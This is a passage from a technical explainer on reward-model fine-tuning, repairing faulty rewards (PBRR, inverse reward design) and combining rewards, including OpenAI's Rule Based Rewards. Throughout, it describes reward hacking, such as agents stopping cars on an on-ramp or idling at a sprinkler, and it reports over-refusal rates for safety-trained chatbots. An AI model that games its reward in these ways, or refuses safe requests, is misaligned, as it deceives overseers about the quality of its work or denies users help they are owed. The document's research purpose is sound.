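This removes the part of n that conflicts with m. For example, if m = (1, 0) and n = (−3, 4), the result is (0, 4). A small step of size η against the original n would raise the old loss by about 3η, while a step against the projected gradient would leave it unchanged to first order.

The protection is approximate and applies only to the old examples in the current batch, and only for small steps. The developers used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately, so the actual step may not stay at right angles to m. The method also needs the old comparisons, which a developer who has only the finished reward model may not have.

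Accuracy on old test comparisons fell slightly, from 77.6% to 76.5%. It rose from 67.2% to 74.7% on new comparisons about visual quality, and from 67.4% to 79.8% on new comparisons about how well a picture matched its prompt. These results are consistent with little forgetting, but *HPSv3++* gives no figures for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so it is unclear how much the projection helped or whether simply mixing old and new comparisons would have done as well.

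In a second stage, the developers froze the model's vision encoder and language model but trained the small component that passes image information from the encoder to the language model. The frozen language model therefore received different inputs and could produce different features. Accuracy on the old test comparisons rose to 86.7%. This stage also trained the model to rank images from different generators, which may have contributed to the gain if many of the old test pairs were of that kind.

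### Old scores and old behaviour

Only a separate correction, g, guarantees that the old reward term, r0, gives the same score to the same behaviour throughout training. A developer who only needs the old scores can do just as well by saving a copy of the old model before fine-tuning. Freezing is useful because it keeps r0 in the objective, where it can influence the new policy to a degree that depends on g.

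Suppose r0 gives a robot 10 for following directly behind a person and 4 for walking on the person's right while brushing against them. If g adds 0 to the first score and 8 to the second, the totals are 10 and 12, so the robot brushes against the person. The scores from r0 have not changed, but retention, measured as the frozen reward the robot's behaviour earns, has fallen from 10 to 4. Cao and colleagues' experiment with a reversed reward is an extreme case, because the agent succeeded at the task by learning behaviour that r0 scored badly.

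The old behaviour can also persist when the scores change. For the drawer task, Marta and colleagues used EPIC, a distance that ignores potential-based shaping and positive rescaling, to measure how far each adapted reward had moved from the original. The distance was 0.216 for the adapter, 0.257 for SURF, 0.311 for co-training and 0.327 for fine-tuning. Although the adapter had changed the reward, its policy still earned the most reward on the original task.

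Developers therefore have to measure retention on the new policy's behaviour. They can run the policy and add up the rewards from r0 or from a saved copy of the old model. That total may mislead if the policy reaches situations where nobody checked the old model's scores. It can also stay high when the policy loses one part of the old task but succeeds at another. In the robot-following test, SURF had the highest success rate, but the robot's built-in collision avoidance had to intervene in 8 of SURF's 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 for the adapter.

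## Repairing a frozen reward that is wrong

Keeping the old behaviour is only useful if the frozen reward scored it correctly. Reinforcement learning tends to find errors in r0. Suppose ten behaviours are equally good, and r0 scores each one a little too high or too low at random. A policy trained on r0 will settle on the behaviour that r0 overrates most. It will avoid the behaviours that r0 underrates, so nobody sees those errors.

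A reward can therefore look sound on ordinary behaviour and still fail in training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as a case where the faulty reward correlates with the true one on the states and actions that some base policy visits, but a policy trained on the faulty reward earns less true reward than the base policy. For example, a reward for average speed may seem a good way to shorten journeys, because the two go together among human drivers. But suppose 20 cars average 25 metres per second while one of them merges from an on-ramp. If that car stops on the ramp and the other 19 speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.5, although the stopped car never arrives.

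The failure may appear only once the policy becomes capable enough. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies of different sizes on a reward for average speed. The smaller policies merged from the ramp, slightly slowing other traffic, but the larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, and the true reward fell sharply. They also cite Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in which agents trained on a frozen reward predictor eventually got high predicted scores but low real ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models. A high score indicates real quality early in training, but later the model produces unfamiliar responses whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

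The correction g can remove such a fault only after the comparisons include the overrated behaviour. This coverage problem also affects language models trained on an automatic pass-or-fail check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses how audits can provide the information needed to correct the check's mistakes, and how audits with errors or limited coverage can undermine the correction.

### Comparing the policy with a reference policy

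Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their repair method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), to bring the overrated behaviour into the comparisons. Each round has four steps:

1. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on r0 + g. In the first round g is zero, so the policy exploits whatever faults r0 has.
2. The system collects k episodes from this policy and k from a reference policy. It pairs every episode from one with every episode from the other, which makes k² pairs.
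3. A labeller chooses the better episode in each pair.
4. The optimiser resets g and fits it to all the comparisons collected so far.

The reference policy could be a set of simple rules, an older controller or a policy that imitates a few demonstrations. If every episode from the current policy exploits the same loophole, the reference policy can supply an episode that doesn't, which the labeller can then prefer.

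The loss in step 4 has three parts:

loss = comparison loss for r0 + g
+ λ1 × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over pairs that r0 ranks as the labeller does
+ λ2 × average of g(preferred episode)² over the other pairs

Here g(A) is the discounted sum of the correction over episode A. The comparison loss is the usual cross-entropy. The λ1 penalty keeps g near zero on pairs that r0 already ranks as the labeller does. The λ2 penalty discourages raising the preferred episode's score but doesn't limit lowering the rejected episode's score. Which penalty applies to a pair depends only on the original r0, so a pair never changes group as g is trained.

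The one-sided penalty is based on the belief that rewards usually fail by being too high. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking happen this way, because designers misjudge how small rewards add up or fail to foresee a loophole. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as a case where the specified reward greatly exceeds the true one for some state and action.

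Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define an optimistic reward as one that is at least as high as the true reward everywhere. Comparisons of equal-length episodes cannot test this condition, because adding a constant to r0 changes both episodes' returns by the same amount. The practical concern is whether r0 overrates bad behaviour relative to good behaviour.

### One misranked pair

Suppose r0 scores episode A at 10 and episode B at 8.5, but the labeller prefers B. For simplicity, assume training can change g(A) and g(B) separately. The gap is 1.5, as in the earlier worked example, so the comparison loss pushes g(A) down and g(B) up, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.82.

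Suppose training continues until B has a probability of 0.9, which requires B to lead by 2.2. The correction then has to shift the difference by 3.7. With the comparison loss alone, each episode supplies half of this:

| Episode | Frozen score | After the comparison loss alone | After adding the one-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, rejected | 10 | 8.15 | 6.3 |
| B, preferred | 8.5 | 10.35 | 8.5 |
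| C, not yet compared | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

With λ2 = 10, g(B) stays close to zero because the penalty on it outweighs the push from the label once g(B) grows beyond a few hundredths. Nearly all of the change comes from lowering A.

After training with the comparison loss alone, B has the highest score, so the next policy copies the reference policy's behaviour. With the penalty added, episode C has the highest score, so the next policy tries it. If C is the best behaviour, one comparison was enough to find it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build a similar example with n possible actions, in which PBRR needs one comparison and a method that compares random pairs needs n/2 on average.

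The approach can also fail. Suppose a fourth behaviour, D, is better than C but has a frozen score of only 5. In the next round the labeller prefers C to B, as r0 predicts, so the λ1 penalty discourages any further change. The policy keeps choosing C, so the labeller never sees D.

The λ1 penalty can also preserve an error in r0. In the earlier example of an agent that can earn reward by circling, r0 ranks two short clips correctly even though its bonus for moving right is wrong. Penalizing corrections on this pair would preserve the bonus. PBRR's use of whole episodes helps, because a long enough episode of circling earns more under r0 than one that reaches the goal, and the labeller can then contradict r0. The penalties also apply only to the total correction over an episode, so corrections of +5 on one step and about −5 on another can go almost unpenalized.

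If r0 underrates a good behaviour, the correction may need to raise its score, which the one-sided penalty discourages. The penalties therefore have to weaken as evidence accumulates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set both weights to 10 divided by the number of pairs on which r0 agrees with the labels. Raising g(B) by 1 in the example then adds 10 to the loss when r0 has agreed with one label, but only 0.1 when it has agreed with 100. One drawback is that the penalties stay strong longest when r0 agrees with almost none of the labels, even though it then needs the largest changes.

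### Four tasks with faulty rewards

The experiments used four simulated tasks, each with a hand-written reward that leads to reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the frozen reward | Resulting behaviour | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates real government strategies | 6,241 |
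| Insulin dosing | Puts the financial cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a human driving model | 361 |
| Tomato watering | Makes tomatoes look watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | Learned to water only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

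Pan and colleagues introduced the first three as tests of reward hacking, although the faulty reward in their insulin task included health but not cost. The tomato task comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rearranged the tomatoes to make it harder.

The researchers simulated the labels by sampling from the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. The comparisons cover whole episodes, except in the insulin task, where they split each 5,760-step episode into three. One round of the pandemic task requires 6,241 judgements, which would be demanding for people. These judgements concern only 158 episodes, so ranking the episodes might capture much of the same information with less work.

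Tests of this kind need a true reward that a computer can calculate exactly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that suitable tasks are hard to find for language models. In ordinary mathematics training, checking the answer leaves no loophole to study, while realistic software tasks have loopholes but their true reward takes a lot of resources to judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds loopholes into existing environments so that a program can detect their use.

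The experiments compared PBRR with five baselines. One trained on r0 without any labels and penalised the policy for visiting different states from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch, one with this penalty and one without. The other two learned a correction with the comparison loss alone, again with and without the penalty. The penalty's settings were chosen using the true reward, an advantage PBRR did not have.

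After two rounds, PBRR's policies earned substantially more true reward than every baseline's on three of the four tasks, and PBRR tied with learning from scratch on the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline on every task, and its policies were better than the reference policy on all four. Several baselines improved in one round and got worse in the next, so a developer without access to the true reward would not know which round's policy to keep.

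These main results average only three runs per method. For the significance tests, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran PBRR and four baselines six more times each, though for fewer rounds on every task except tomato watering. On all tasks but traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each baseline in at least one round, and no baseline was significantly better than PBRR once labelling had begun. One significant round is weak evidence when there are several to choose from. It is more reassuring that, from the second round onwards, PBRR's average over the middle five runs was never below any baseline's.

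The repaired rewards were also tested by training new policies from different starting points. On the three larger tasks, these policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. When training continued for much longer than in the repair rounds, results held steady on traffic and improved on the pandemic task, but eventually declined on insulin dosing. Extra training can evidently expose a policy to faults that no comparison has covered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for no longer than the policies used during the repair, which limits how far a developer can rely on the repaired reward.

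On the tomato task, slightly noisier labels did not change PBRR's results. Doubling the noise, so that a pair labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time, made the results worse. PBRR also failed to reach near-optimal performance on this task when the frozen reward, r0, was an untrained neural network. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest learning a reward from scratch if the old one contains no useful information.

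The PBRR paper also tests rewards that it describes as pessimistic. In the tomato task, r0 penalized visiting some of the tomatoes. PBRR still reached near-optimal performance but needed more comparisons. In the traffic task, r0 lacked the reward for speed, and PBRR repaired it with one round of labels. In the pandemic task, r0 had a penalty for critical cases that was reduced by a factor of 20. PBRR repaired this reward too, but a smaller penalty makes a reward more optimistic by the paper's own definition, so the result is little evidence of how PBRR handles pessimistic rewards.

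### Whether the loss or the comparisons made the difference

To test the two parts of PBRR separately, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept its comparisons but fitted g with the comparison loss alone. The policies earned less true reward on all four tasks and were less stable. The researchers then used PBRR's three-part loss to train the other methods that learn a correction. These methods still needed more comparisons than PBRR on every task except traffic. Both the loss and the comparisons therefore matter, at least on three of the tasks.

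The tomato task shows what goes wrong without each part. Cao and colleagues' method trains several plain corrections and, to target uncertainty, requests labels for the pairs of episodes on which the corrections disagree most. All the episodes come from the current policy, which at first heads straight for the sprinkler. Three tomatoes lie along the way, and the labels favour episodes that water more of them. The correction raises the reward for watering those three, and the next policy returns to the same area. The tomatoes elsewhere remain unvisited, so additional labels reveal little about the rest of the task.

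Cao and colleagues had good results with this method on robot arms. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the frozen rewards in those experiments already took the policy part of the way to the goal. Another possible difference is the scale of the rewards. The baseline kept Cao and colleagues' limit of −1 to 1 on the correction at each step, so it could change the gap in reward between two steps by at most 2, which may be too little for a hand-written reward on a larger scale.

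Comparing with the reference policy reveals the sprinkler problem, but using the comparison loss alone causes a different failure. The reference policy, which visits three tomatoes, gets the preferred label, so the correction raises the reward for its moves. The next policy copies those moves and skips the other tomatoes, just as the policy in the worked example copied B.

Learning from scratch failed in a different way. After 1,800 comparisons, the new reward correctly associated tomatoes with good episodes, but it gave the agent credit for every step spent at a tomato, while the true reward gives credit only for the first visit. As a result, the agent stayed at one tomato instead of watering the rest.

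The two penalties partly substitute for each other. Removing either one made no difference on the traffic and tomato tasks. Removing the λ1 penalty did more harm on the pandemic task, while removing the one-sided penalty did more harm on insulin dosing. In another test, half of the comparisons paired two episodes from the current policy. This mixture gave worse early results on the tomato and pandemic tasks but eventually did better than PBRR on the pandemic task, perhaps because comparisons with a much weaker reference policy become less useful as the current policy improves.

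An untrained reference policy that acted at random worked about as well as the original reference policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policy's coverage of states and actions matters more than its performance. This makes PBRR easier to use than methods that keep the policy close to a reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising a new policy for visiting different states and actions from the reference policy can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy. However, if the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the new policy poor too.

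### Two guarantees with different assumptions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that PBRR's total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T. Regret is the return an agent gives up by not following the best policy. The upper bound on average regret per round therefore roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

This result assumes that an episode's true return is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights and features have known bounds, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also applies to a variant that explores more. In each round, the variant compares the current policy with the reference policy only if both could still be optimal and comparing them would be nearly as informative as the best available comparison. Otherwise, it compares the most informative pair of policies.

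The experiments on the four tasks left out this check because finding the set of possibly optimal policies is not practical with a neural-network reward. Up to constants, the bound matches that of an earlier method that learns without a frozen reward, so it does not show that starting from r0 saves labels.

An appendix reports tests of the variant on three tiny random environments with six states and three actions. In runs of 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half. However, the tests had to use a far less cautious setting than the theorem's, because with the theorem's setting the method would not have ruled out any policy in a practical number of rounds.

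The other result covers the version used in the experiments. It says that if the policy is the same in two successive rounds, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The proof is short:

1. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so the repaired reward ranks each of its episodes at least as high as any episode from the reference policy.
2. The policy has not changed, so the previous round's comparisons already cover these episodes.
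3. The repaired reward agrees with all the labels, so the labeller must also have ranked the policy's episodes at least as high.

The second step avoids the coverage problem by assuming that the system compares every episode either policy can produce. The proof also requires the penalties on g to fade to zero and the labels to be free of noise and based on regret, which is how much each action gives up compared with the best one. The simulated labels in the experiments were noisy and based on return instead. With a random reference policy, the theorem guarantees only a policy at least as good as acting at random, so the good results in that setting must have another explanation.

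### Treating the given reward as evidence

A developer can also respond to a faulty reward without collecting comparisons. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the given reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. For possible true weights w, the probability that the designer would write r0 is proportional to

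exp(β × w · φ)

where φ counts the features that an agent trained on r0 encounters in the designer's environment, and β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Inverse Reward Design uses a test environment called Lavaland, a grid with dirt, grass and targets. The designer forgets about lava, which appears only after the robot goes into use. Because the designer's environment has no lava, the reward the designer wrote is equally likely whatever weight the true reward gives lava. The robot can infer from this that it does not know whether lava is harmful.

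The robot then plans for the worst case. Suppose crossing one lava square saves four steps, each with a reward of −1, and the weight on lava could be 0 or −10. The shortcut gains 4 if the weight is 0 but loses 6 if it is −10, so the robot takes the longer route. An agent that accepts r0 as written would take the shortcut.

In the experiments, this method also reduced reward hacking caused by two sensors whose readings matched during design but differed afterwards. The robot still avoided lava when it received only 50 raw measurements per square and had no lava detector. Results were worse when the designer based r0 on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target.

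Inverse reward design deals with behaviour that nobody has compared, which is where PBRR is weakest. It does so by making the robot cautious, but caution does not reveal the true reward. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Their method also has to solve a planning problem repeatedly and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features.

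The main assumption is that the given reward produces approximately optimal behaviour in the designer's environment, according to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the same idea. This rules out the four tasks above, because in PBRR's tasks the reward already fails in the environment it was written for. Treating the resulting behaviour as evidence of the designer's wishes would suggest, for example, that the designer wanted blocked on-ramps.

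### Correcting actions instead of rewards

People can also show the agent a better action. In *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a labeller views a short segment of the agent's behaviour, picks a state in which the agent acted badly, and supplies another action. If every action was fine, the labeller does nothing.

The algorithm uses these corrections to change the agent's action values, Q(s, a). If the labeller recommends action a*, the loss is

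max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

where m(a) is zero for the recommended action and a fixed margin for every other action. Suppose an agent values accelerating at 5 and braking at 3, the labeller recommends braking, and the margin is 1. The loss is 6 − 3 = 3, and it reaches zero when braking leads by at least 1. The agent then continues to learn from the faulty reward, with the margin loss still active, so that the effects of the corrections spread to earlier states. On states without a label, it also imitates the choices of a recent copy of itself, which keeps its policy from changing too quickly.

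This method leaves the frozen reward wrong and uses a separate loss to counteract its effect on the agent's choices. It produces no corrected reward that a developer could inspect or reuse for a different agent, although the developer could keep the labels.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated motorway driving, with labels on at most 1% of the agent's steps. In most tests, the labeller was a previously trained agent. In the game Boxing, an agent trained only on the faulty reward scored 2, while the combined method scored 62 with the larger set of labels, close to the labeller's 66. In Seaquest, the corresponding scores were 707 and 1,275, and the labeller scored 1,072. The combined method was also robust when up to about a quarter of the corrections were random. The faulty reward and the labels each helped to compensate for errors in the other.

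A small study with real people used 500 corrections per task. In the driving task, the reward only penalised crashes. The agent trained with both this reward and the corrections drove fast and overtook other cars, which agents trained on the reward alone never learned to do. It still crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for an agent that only imitated the corrections.

Corrections apply to situations the agent has reached, so they address behaviour that the frozen reward overrates when that behaviour appears. But the labeller must name a better action, which may be harder than choosing between two outcomes. For example, a labeller can see that one month of blood-sugar readings looks healthier than another without knowing which of several thousand insulin doses to change.

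## Building an objective from separate rewards

A developer who has repaired one reward often has to combine it with others. For example, a company may have separate rewards for its chatbot's helpfulness, refusal of dangerous requests and use of a set format. Ideally, a developer could add, remove or replace one reward without changing the rest. Whether this is possible depends on what each reward learned to measure and on how the developer combines them.

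### What a weighted sum can express

The most common combination is a weighted sum:

total = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + …

Each weight both converts units and sets how much its reward matters. If helpfulness scores range from 0 to 100 and safety scores from 0 to 1, equal weights give safety almost no influence. Rescaling both rewards to the same spread prevents this at the start of training, but the designer still has to decide how much gain in helpfulness would offset a given loss of safety. One term can also dominate later in training if the policy finds an easy way to keep raising it.

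A developer can instead set a limit and calculate the weight from it. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) combine a frozen reward model r with a frozen cost model c, which scores harm. They score responses by r − λc and choose the weight λ so that the average cost stays within a limit. With a KL penalty of strength β, the formula behind DPO gives the best policy for this combined score.

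Raising λ never raises this policy's average cost, so a binary search can find the right value. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, a harmful one with reward 3 and cost 1, and a harmless one with reward 1 and cost 0. With β = 1, the odds of the harmful response are exp(2 − λ), so keeping it to 10% of responses requires λ = 4.2. If the cost model scored the same harm as 100, the same 10% limit would correspond to an average cost of 10, λ would be 0.042, and the policy would behave identically.

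Chittepu and colleagues estimate λ from sampled responses to a small set of prompts, then use the combined score to guide an unchanged language model. They report a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The estimate may be wrong if users send different kinds of prompts from those in the sample.

The exact weights do not always matter much. *ENCORE* (2025) combines separate scores for a set of safety rules. On a standard test of safety judgements, random weights gave 84.2% accuracy and equal weights 85.5%, while weights based on the entropy of the scores did best. The gap between random and equal weights was largest on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, where random weights gave 65.3% and equal weights 70.4%. However, this test uses a fixed set of responses, and a policy trained on the sum may exploit weaknesses in it that those responses don't expose.

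Maximizing a weighted sum of rewards can't produce some trade-offs, whatever positive weights are used. For example, if policy A scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, policy B scores 0 and 10, and policy C scores 4 on both, then either A or B always has a higher weighted sum than C.

| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

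C never scores highest, because A or B always scores at least 5. Yet C is safer than A and more helpful than B. Choosing between A and B by a coin toss beats C on average, with a mean of 5 on both measures, but every answer is then either unsafe or useless. The limit on average cost has the same weakness, since a policy can meet it with a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones. A developer who wants every answer to score at least 3 on both measures needs a different rule, such as rejecting any answer that scores below 3 on either.

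### Why a correction does not transfer

A correction g is even less of a module than an ordinary reward. After enough labels on overall quality, g approximates the true reward minus r0. If a developer replaces r0 with another reward r1, the new total is

r1 + g = true reward + (r1 − r0)

This is right only where r1 scores behaviour the way r0 did. The table uses the earlier pair of segments, where r0 scores A 1.5 above B, and is calculated on the assumption that the replacement r1 is perfectly accurate. All the numbers are differences between A and B.

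| Share who prefer A | r1 (accurate) | g, fitted to r0 | r1 + g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −2.35 | −3.20 |
| 62% | +0.49 | −1.01 | −0.52 |

Upgrading the frozen reward to r1 can make the total worse if the old correction is kept. When 30% of people prefer A, the correction repeats an unnecessary change, and the total predicts that only 4% will prefer A. When 62% prefer A, the correction reverses r1's correct ranking.

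The error can be worse in Cao and colleagues' design, where g receives the frozen reward's value as an input. If r0 had the wrong sign, g may have learned to output −2 times that value. When an accurate r1 replaces r0, the total becomes r1 − 2r1 = −r1, which ranks everything backwards.

Two corrections to the same reward can't simply be added together either. If two teams each fit a correction to r0 using comparisons labeled for overall quality, r0 + g1 + g2 subtracts r0's errors twice. The developer can instead pool the comparisons to fit a new correction, or reuse them to refit g whenever r0 changes.

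A reward trained from scratch on one aspect, such as how far to the right a robot stays, doesn't compensate for another reward's mistakes, so it is safer to reuse in a different objective. MODPO relies on rewards of this kind. The reward's weight still has to suit the scale of the rewards it is combined with.

### Rule Based Rewards

OpenAI used a fitted safety term in work that Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They started with a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, for prompts that didn't ask for anything unsafe. They kept it fixed and added a safety term built from simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgemental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for prompt p and response c is

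total(p, c) = r0(p, c) + Σ w(i) φ(i)(p, c)

where the features φ(i) are these probabilities, along with the probabilities of broader classes such as "ideal response". There are about 20 features for each type of request. Training changes only the weights w.

The developers wrote rules for ranking responses. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, which ranks above an answer containing the forbidden content. They then had a language model generate four responses of varying quality for each of about 6,700 prompts, and fitted the weights with a hinge loss:

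loss = max(0, 1 + total(worse response) − total(better response))

The frozen reward is inside the loss, as in the freeze-and-correct method. Suppose r0 gives a forbidden answer 4 and a good refusal 2, and the margin is 1. The loss is 3 when the safety term scores both equally, and it reaches zero once the safety term favours the refusal by 3. After that, the pair no longer affects the weights. A cross-entropy loss would keep widening the gap, since the rules always give the same ranking. But the margin is in r0's units, so a margin of 1 means little if r0's scores vary by hundreds.

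Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts for each type of request were enough. People labelled only 518 responses, which the developers used to improve the instructions for the language model that checks the statements. The smallest version of that model judged 44% of the statements correctly, and the largest judged 94%.

The table compares chatbots trained on the helpfulness reward alone, on a reward model that also learned from human safety labels, and on the helpfulness reward plus the rules. The two middle columns show judgements by researchers who did not know which chatbot had written each response. The last column shows assessments by Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations.

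| Training reward | Free of forbidden content | Safe requests answered | Judged safe by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

The rules removed most unsafe answers with little increase in over-refusal (refusing safe requests). Human labels made the chatbot safer than the rules did, but increased over-refusal much more. This comparison depends on how well the human data were collected. In an earlier attempt, the chatbot trained on human labels refused every safe request in the test because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. The developers corrected the data before running the comparison above.

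Besides having a different reward, the chatbot trained with rules also began by imitating ideal responses. Without that stage it was still safe but refused safe requests more often. Over-refusal also rose slightly when the developers dropped the frozen reward r0 for safety-related prompts and used the rules alone, which suggests that r0 helped on those prompts too.

Fitting the weights worked better than choosing them by hand. With hand-set weights between −1 and 1, a medium-sized chatbot used the ideal style in 2.9% of cases where it should refuse. Multiplying those weights by 10 raised this to 67.5%, and fitted weights reached 76.7%. Both hand-set versions gave the rules the same relative importance, so the gain between them came from the larger scale of the weights relative to r0.

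Mu and colleagues also added the rules to other reward models. Over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points when they added them to a reward model trained on human safety labels. This is evidence that the same rules can work with another reward model, but not that the same weights can, because their procedure fits the weights separately for each reward model.

Later work generates the rules automatically or applies the approach to other tasks. *AutoRule* (2025) has a reasoning model explain why one response is better than another, extracts rules from the explanations, merges duplicates, and rewards responses for satisfying the rules. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) applies rewards in the style of Rule Based Rewards to a language model that retrieves safety rules before answering. Its hand-set values include up to 1.5 for a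 safe response to a harmful prompt and a deduction of 0.4 for each faulty retrieval. A response that invents a rule and pretends to have retrieved it gets zero overall, whatever credit it receives elsewhere.

### Rewarding only what another reward misses

Two rewards can also overlap, so that responses that score high on one usually score high on the other. Adding them then counts the shared part twice. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to add only the part of the new reward that the existing reward does not explain.

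The outcome reward comes from a fixed reward model that scores the final answer. The additional reward scores the reasoning a language model writes before answering. For each training question, GPT-4o turns a human or automated preference between two answers into a checklist of things to consider, and another language model scores the reasoning against it. The outcome and checklist scores correlated at 0.46 to 0.50, so they overlapped only partly.

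The method has three steps:

1. The average checklist score, from 2 to 10, becomes c = max(0, (score − 6) / 4).
2. The system keeps a running average k of the ratio between c and the outcome reward, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. The response earns a bonus of 0.05 × max(0, c − k × outcome reward).

Suppose k is 0.9 and a response has an outcome reward of 0.6 and a checklist score of 8.8, so that c = 0.7. The expected value of c is 0.54, the surplus is 0.16 and the bonus is 0.008. A response with the same checklist score but an outcome reward of 0.8 gets no bonus, because its reasoning is no better than expected for that outcome reward. Its total is still higher because the outcome reward has a weight of 0.9.

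Even a bonus as small as 0.008 can determine which response the model learns from if the outcome rewards are nearly equal. This is because the training algorithm compares eight responses to each question and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread within that group.

Liu and colleagues trained five language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using the surplus. Averaged over three benchmarks, each model's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points against the version trained without the checklist, and by 1.7 to 8.8 points against the version trained with the raw checklist score. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark, using the surplus instead of the raw score raised the length-adjusted win rate by 0.4 to 2.0 points.

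These results support subtracting the overlap, but the three benchmarks contain only 480 questions in total, and language models did the judging. The raw score also gives a larger bonus than the surplus, so it may do worse partly because it has too much weight. The subtraction doesn't remove the overlap completely, because it assumes that the expected checklist score is proportional to the outcome reward, which is cruder than fitting a regression.

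The running average makes this reward easier to reuse with a new outcome reward than a fitted correction would. The latest 69 responses carry half the weight in k, so k soon adjusts to the new reward's scale. A frozen g would keep compensating for the reward it was trained with.

### Using a policy in place of its reward

Sometimes the old reward isn't available. A company may release a trained policy without its reward model, or the policy may have learned by imitating people, without any reward. Under certain assumptions, the policy's probabilities can replace the missing reward.

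The derivation applies to an entropy-regularised policy, which maximises reward plus α times its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. The best such policy chooses better actions more often but keeps some chance of choosing others:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α), where V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

The sum runs over all actions. Q(s, a) is the action value under this policy, and V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Three steps lead back to the reward:

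1. Taking logarithms gives α log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).
2. The action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′), averaged over possible next states.
3. Substituting this into the first equation gives α log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s).

The last two terms are potential-based shaping with V as the potential, which leaves the best policies unchanged, so α log π can replace the unknown r in training. For instance, if α = 1 and two actions are worth 2 and 0, the policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.13 and −2.13, which also differ by 2.

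Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, use this to train a policy for the reward r_new + ωr, where r is unknown and ω is its weight. They learn only the difference between the new action values and ω times the old ones:

QR(s, a) = Q_total(s, a) − ωQ(s, a)

Writing out both values cancels the immediate reward ωr, and leaves r_new plus the discounted difference between the next state's values. The old policy supplies ωQ(s′, a′) = ωα log π(a′|s′) + ωV(s′). Since V(s′) is the same for every action, it cancels as well. The result is

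QR(s, a) = r_new(s, a) + γη log Σ exp([QR(s′, a′) + ωα log π(a′|s′)] / η)

where η is the new policy's entropy weight, the sum runs over the next actions a′, and the result is averaged over next states. Neither r nor Q remains. The old policy's α is usually unknown, so Li and colleagues treat ωα as a single number to tune.

They tested the method on four simulated control tasks. The table shows two of them, with results from before the new training to the left of each slash and results from after it to the right. On the motorway, the new reward favoured the rightmost lane, which has the value 1. In the car park, it penalised touching the edges of a parking space.

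| Task and old policy | Success at the old task | Compliance with the new requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, trained on a reward | 97.2% / 97.2% | Average lane 0.46 / 0.97 |
| Motorway, trained by imitation | 96.0% / 93.0% | Average lane 0.50 / 0.99 |
| Parking, trained on a reward | 99.1% / 98.7% | No contact in 57.6% / 96.1% |
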